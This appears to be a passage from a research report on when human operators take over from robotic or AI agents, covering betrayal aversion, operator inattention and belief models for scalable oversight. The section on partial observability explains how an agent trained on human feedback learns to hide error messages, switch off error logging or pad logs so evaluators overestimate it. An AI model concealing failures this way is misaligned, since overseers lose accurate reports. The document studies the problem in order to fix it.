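Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people are less willing to take a risk when another person decides the outcome. Participants could take $10 for certain or a gamble that paid them $15 or $8. In one version, a lottery decided the outcome. In another, the lottery also determined the earnings of a partner who made no choice. In the third, the partner decided, and earned $15 by giving the participant $15 or $22 by leaving them with $8.

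Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each participant for their minimum acceptable probability of the good outcome. The gamble went ahead only if the actual probability, which participants didn't know, was at least as high as their minimum, so they had no reason to misstate it. This minimum corresponds to the threshold for b in the decision rule and would be about 0.29 for someone who cared only about their average earnings.

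| What decides the outcome | Participants who decided | Average minimum acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 25 | 0.37 |
| Lottery that also affects a partner | 29 | 0.32 |
| Partner | 31 | 0.54 |

Participants demanded significantly better odds from a person than from either lottery. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute this to a dislike of being betrayed, beyond the loss of money. A low opinion of strangers should not explain the difference, because participants were asked what probability they would need, not what they expected. Some may still have confused the two, although everyone first had to pass a quiz on the rules.

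A higher threshold doesn't show which of the three values changed, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge. If we treat the averages as one person's answers, and values as dollars, the rise from 0.32 to 0.54 has at least three possible explanations. Betrayal could feel like losing another $3.50, keeping control could be worth about $1.60, or $15 could be worth $3 less when it depends on someone's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour betrayal because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had let them down. This is evidence that people resent betrayal, but it doesn't establish how much of the rise betrayal explains.

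*Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found the same general pattern across Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Betrayal aversion might also help explain why participants in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's experiments delegated more readily to an AI than to a human. The participants could have had the same b for both but a lower r_F for the human.

It is less clear whether people feel betrayed by machines. The partner in the game gains $7 by disappointing the participant, while a robot arm gains nothing by dropping a glass. The result may apply better to a shopping agent that recommends an expensive product because the agent's maker earns a commission.

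### Doubts about what the agent is trying to do

The partner in the trust game needs no skill to choose the fair outcome, so the participant can doubt only what the partner wants. People may have similar doubts about an artificial agent, and these are hard to classify as distrust or dislike.

Suppose an owner is sure the arm can carry a glass anywhere but thinks there is a 40% chance it will put the glass in the bin instead of on the tray. The owner values a glass on the tray at 2, a glass in the bin at −4, and taking over at 0.

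| Definition of success | b | r_S | Value of letting the arm continue | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glass reaches the tray | 0.6 | 2 | −0.4 | Distrust |
| The arm does what it set out to do | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | Dislike |

The owner takes control 60% of the time under either definition. This report uses the second definition, so the takeover counts as dislike. But the r_S of −0.4 is an average that includes the owner's belief about the arm's goal. A better grip would not reassure the owner, and leaving the glass alone would give up something they want. The arm should instead show the owner where it is taking the glass.

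A guarantee that "the arm will succeed" is therefore ambiguous. If the owner takes it to mean that the arm will do what it is trying to do, they will still take over from the arm 60% of the time. If the experimenter guarantees that the glass will end up on the tray, the rate falls to 12%.

Using both guarantees would show that the operator doubts the arm's goal. But it would give only the product of how likely the operator thinks a wrong goal is and how much they would mind it. To separate the two, the experimenter could also state how often the arm is programmed to use the tray. Without these extra conditions, we have to assume that the operator knows what the arm is trying to do.

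### When nobody takes over

An operator may not take over because they approve of what the agent is doing or trust it, but also because they aren't watching. In the experiment so far, we have assumed that the operator watches every attempt.

Suppose operator B watches only half the attempts, chosen at random. B's takeover rate falls from 56% to 28% in the guaranteed condition, from 80% to 40% in the told condition, and from 73% to 37% in the untold condition. The formula still gives b = 0.78, close to the true 0.8. But B now takes over less than half the time in the guaranteed condition, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that B wants the arm to succeed.

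To measure attention, the experimenter could occasionally have the arm do something that anyone watching would stop, such as swinging a laboratory glass towards the floor. The share of these attempts that B misses would show how often B isn't watching. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command was similar. Using this share to correct for inattention assumes that people are equally attentive during ordinary attempts, which may be false if they watch more closely when they distrust the arm or when a valuable glass is at risk. Tracking where operators look would help, although someone can look at the arm while thinking about something else.

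### What the evaluator believes happened

Even attentive people can misunderstand what they see. In an early experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand approved of its behavior because they thought it was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing such approval to what the evaluator believed the agent did.

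Their human belief model includes the features of behaviour that matter to the evaluator, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. For each possible behaviour, it specifies how strongly each feature is really present. For each observation, it specifies how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. If R_i is the value the evaluator puts on feature i, then

true value = Σ λ_i·R_i

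evaluation = Σ ε_i·R_i

where λ_i is the feature's real strength and ε_i its believed strength. Lang and Forré ask how much we can learn about true values if we know the evaluations and the belief model. The remaining ambiguity consists of changes to the R_i that leave every evaluation the same but alter the true value of some behaviour.

In one example, an evaluator judges code by its security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because they never notice a vulnerability, their feedback is compatible with any opinion of vulnerabilities, including liking them.

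Adding a piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even if they still miss the hidden one. Suppose they rate some valid code at 3 and otherwise similar code with an obvious vulnerability at −7. A vulnerability must then be worth −10 to them, so if the code they rated at 3 contains a hidden vulnerability, its true value is also −7.

The ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible behaviour are weighted sums of the features that the evaluator believed they saw. Prior knowledge of the evaluator's values can also remove it. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child's ratings of four stories are enough to learn what the child likes, or three if we already know that the value the child puts on scariness is exactly the opposite of the value they put on moral lessons.

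### Covering an unknown belief model

We rarely know a person's beliefs exactly, or even which features matter to them, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker condition called covering. One belief model covers another if, for any values the other allows, it can reproduce both the true value of every behaviour and the evaluator's feedback. If a model covers the evaluator's real one and has no remaining ambiguity, any values in it that fit the feedback give the right value for every behaviour.

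For example, an owner might care about "mess", the amount of broken glass plus the amount of spilled wine. A model that tracks glass and wine separately can represent the owner's model if the same sum also describes the owner's beliefs. We then don't need to know that the owner thinks in terms of mess.

A more detailed model can represent more people, but it may also leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré show this with a robot hand that earns a reward for pressing a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid only from below and doesn't care about its orientation. A model that distinguishes every position can cover the evaluator's model, but it also allows for an evaluator who likes a press in one position and dislikes its mirror image. These opposite values can cancel out in the feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the model requires mirror-image presses to have the same value.

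Lang and Forré propose future experiments that use large AI models to construct belief models covering people's real ones. Their main results assume that evaluators give exact numerical ratings. Most importantly for takeovers, they treat the belief model as known. We can use their theory to help infer what an operator wants once we know what they believe, but we still need another way to measure b.

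### Feedback from people who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues study a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their main example, an agent installs software while a person sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so a short log may mean that it stopped early or that it hid a failure.

Suppose an open failure is 5 points worse for the person than stopping early, and a concealed one is 10 points worse. If they think there is a 20% chance that a short log conceals a failure, they will value the log at −2 on average, which is better than −5 for an honest error message. An agent trained on this feedback will learn to hide its errors because the person trusts it too much.

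Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that when ordinary training on such feedback produces behaviour that isn't the best available, the agent differs from the best behaviour in one of two ways, or both. It makes people overestimate it more, or it does worse in order to make them underestimate it less. An agent could do the latter by filling the log with proof of its success that the person doesn't want to read.

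Accounting for the person's beliefs can solve the problem. In one example, a short log may mean that the agent quietly installed an extra program or that it stopped before trying. If other logs show that stopping is worth 1, and the person thinks a quiet installation is 40% likely and values the short log at 3, then a quiet installation must be worth 6. Lang, Foote and colleagues also prove that, when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values.

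In other cases, the ambiguity remains even when we know the person's beliefs exactly. An agent may succeed with error messages switched on or off, and the log may look the same either way. Suppose the person values this log at 5 and thinks there is a 20% chance that the messages were off. They could value both kinds of success at 5, or they could value success at 0 with the messages on and 25 with them off, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5. An agent trained on the second interpretation would switch off error messages. To rule out that interpretation, we could show the person which setting the agent used or assume that they don't value hidden errors for their own sake.

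### Which ambiguities change the best response

An ambiguity matters in practice if explanations that fit the same data call for different responses. The table gives examples for the table-clearing arm.

| One explanation | Best response | Another explanation | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large values, low k | Same as for smaller values | Smaller values, high k | Same as for larger values |
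| Low b | Show that the arm is reliable | Strong dislike of clumsy failures | Show that the arm is reliable |
| Enjoys control | Offer control | Overestimates their own skill | Show how often their own attempts succeed |
| Doubts the arm's goal | Show where the glass is going | Wants the glass left alone | Leave the glass alone |
| Approves of the action | Continue | Is not watching | Get their attention before an irreversible action |

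Whether an ambiguity matters can also depend on how reliable the arm is. If operator A values a clumsy breakage at −6, A does better to leave the arm alone once its chance of success reaches 0.75. For the operator with a lower b, who values any breakage at −4, that threshold is 0.67. An arm that succeeds 90% of the time should clear the glass for either operator, and one that succeeds half the time should let either take over. The arm's best action depends on which operator is watching only when its chance of success is between 0.67 and 0.75.
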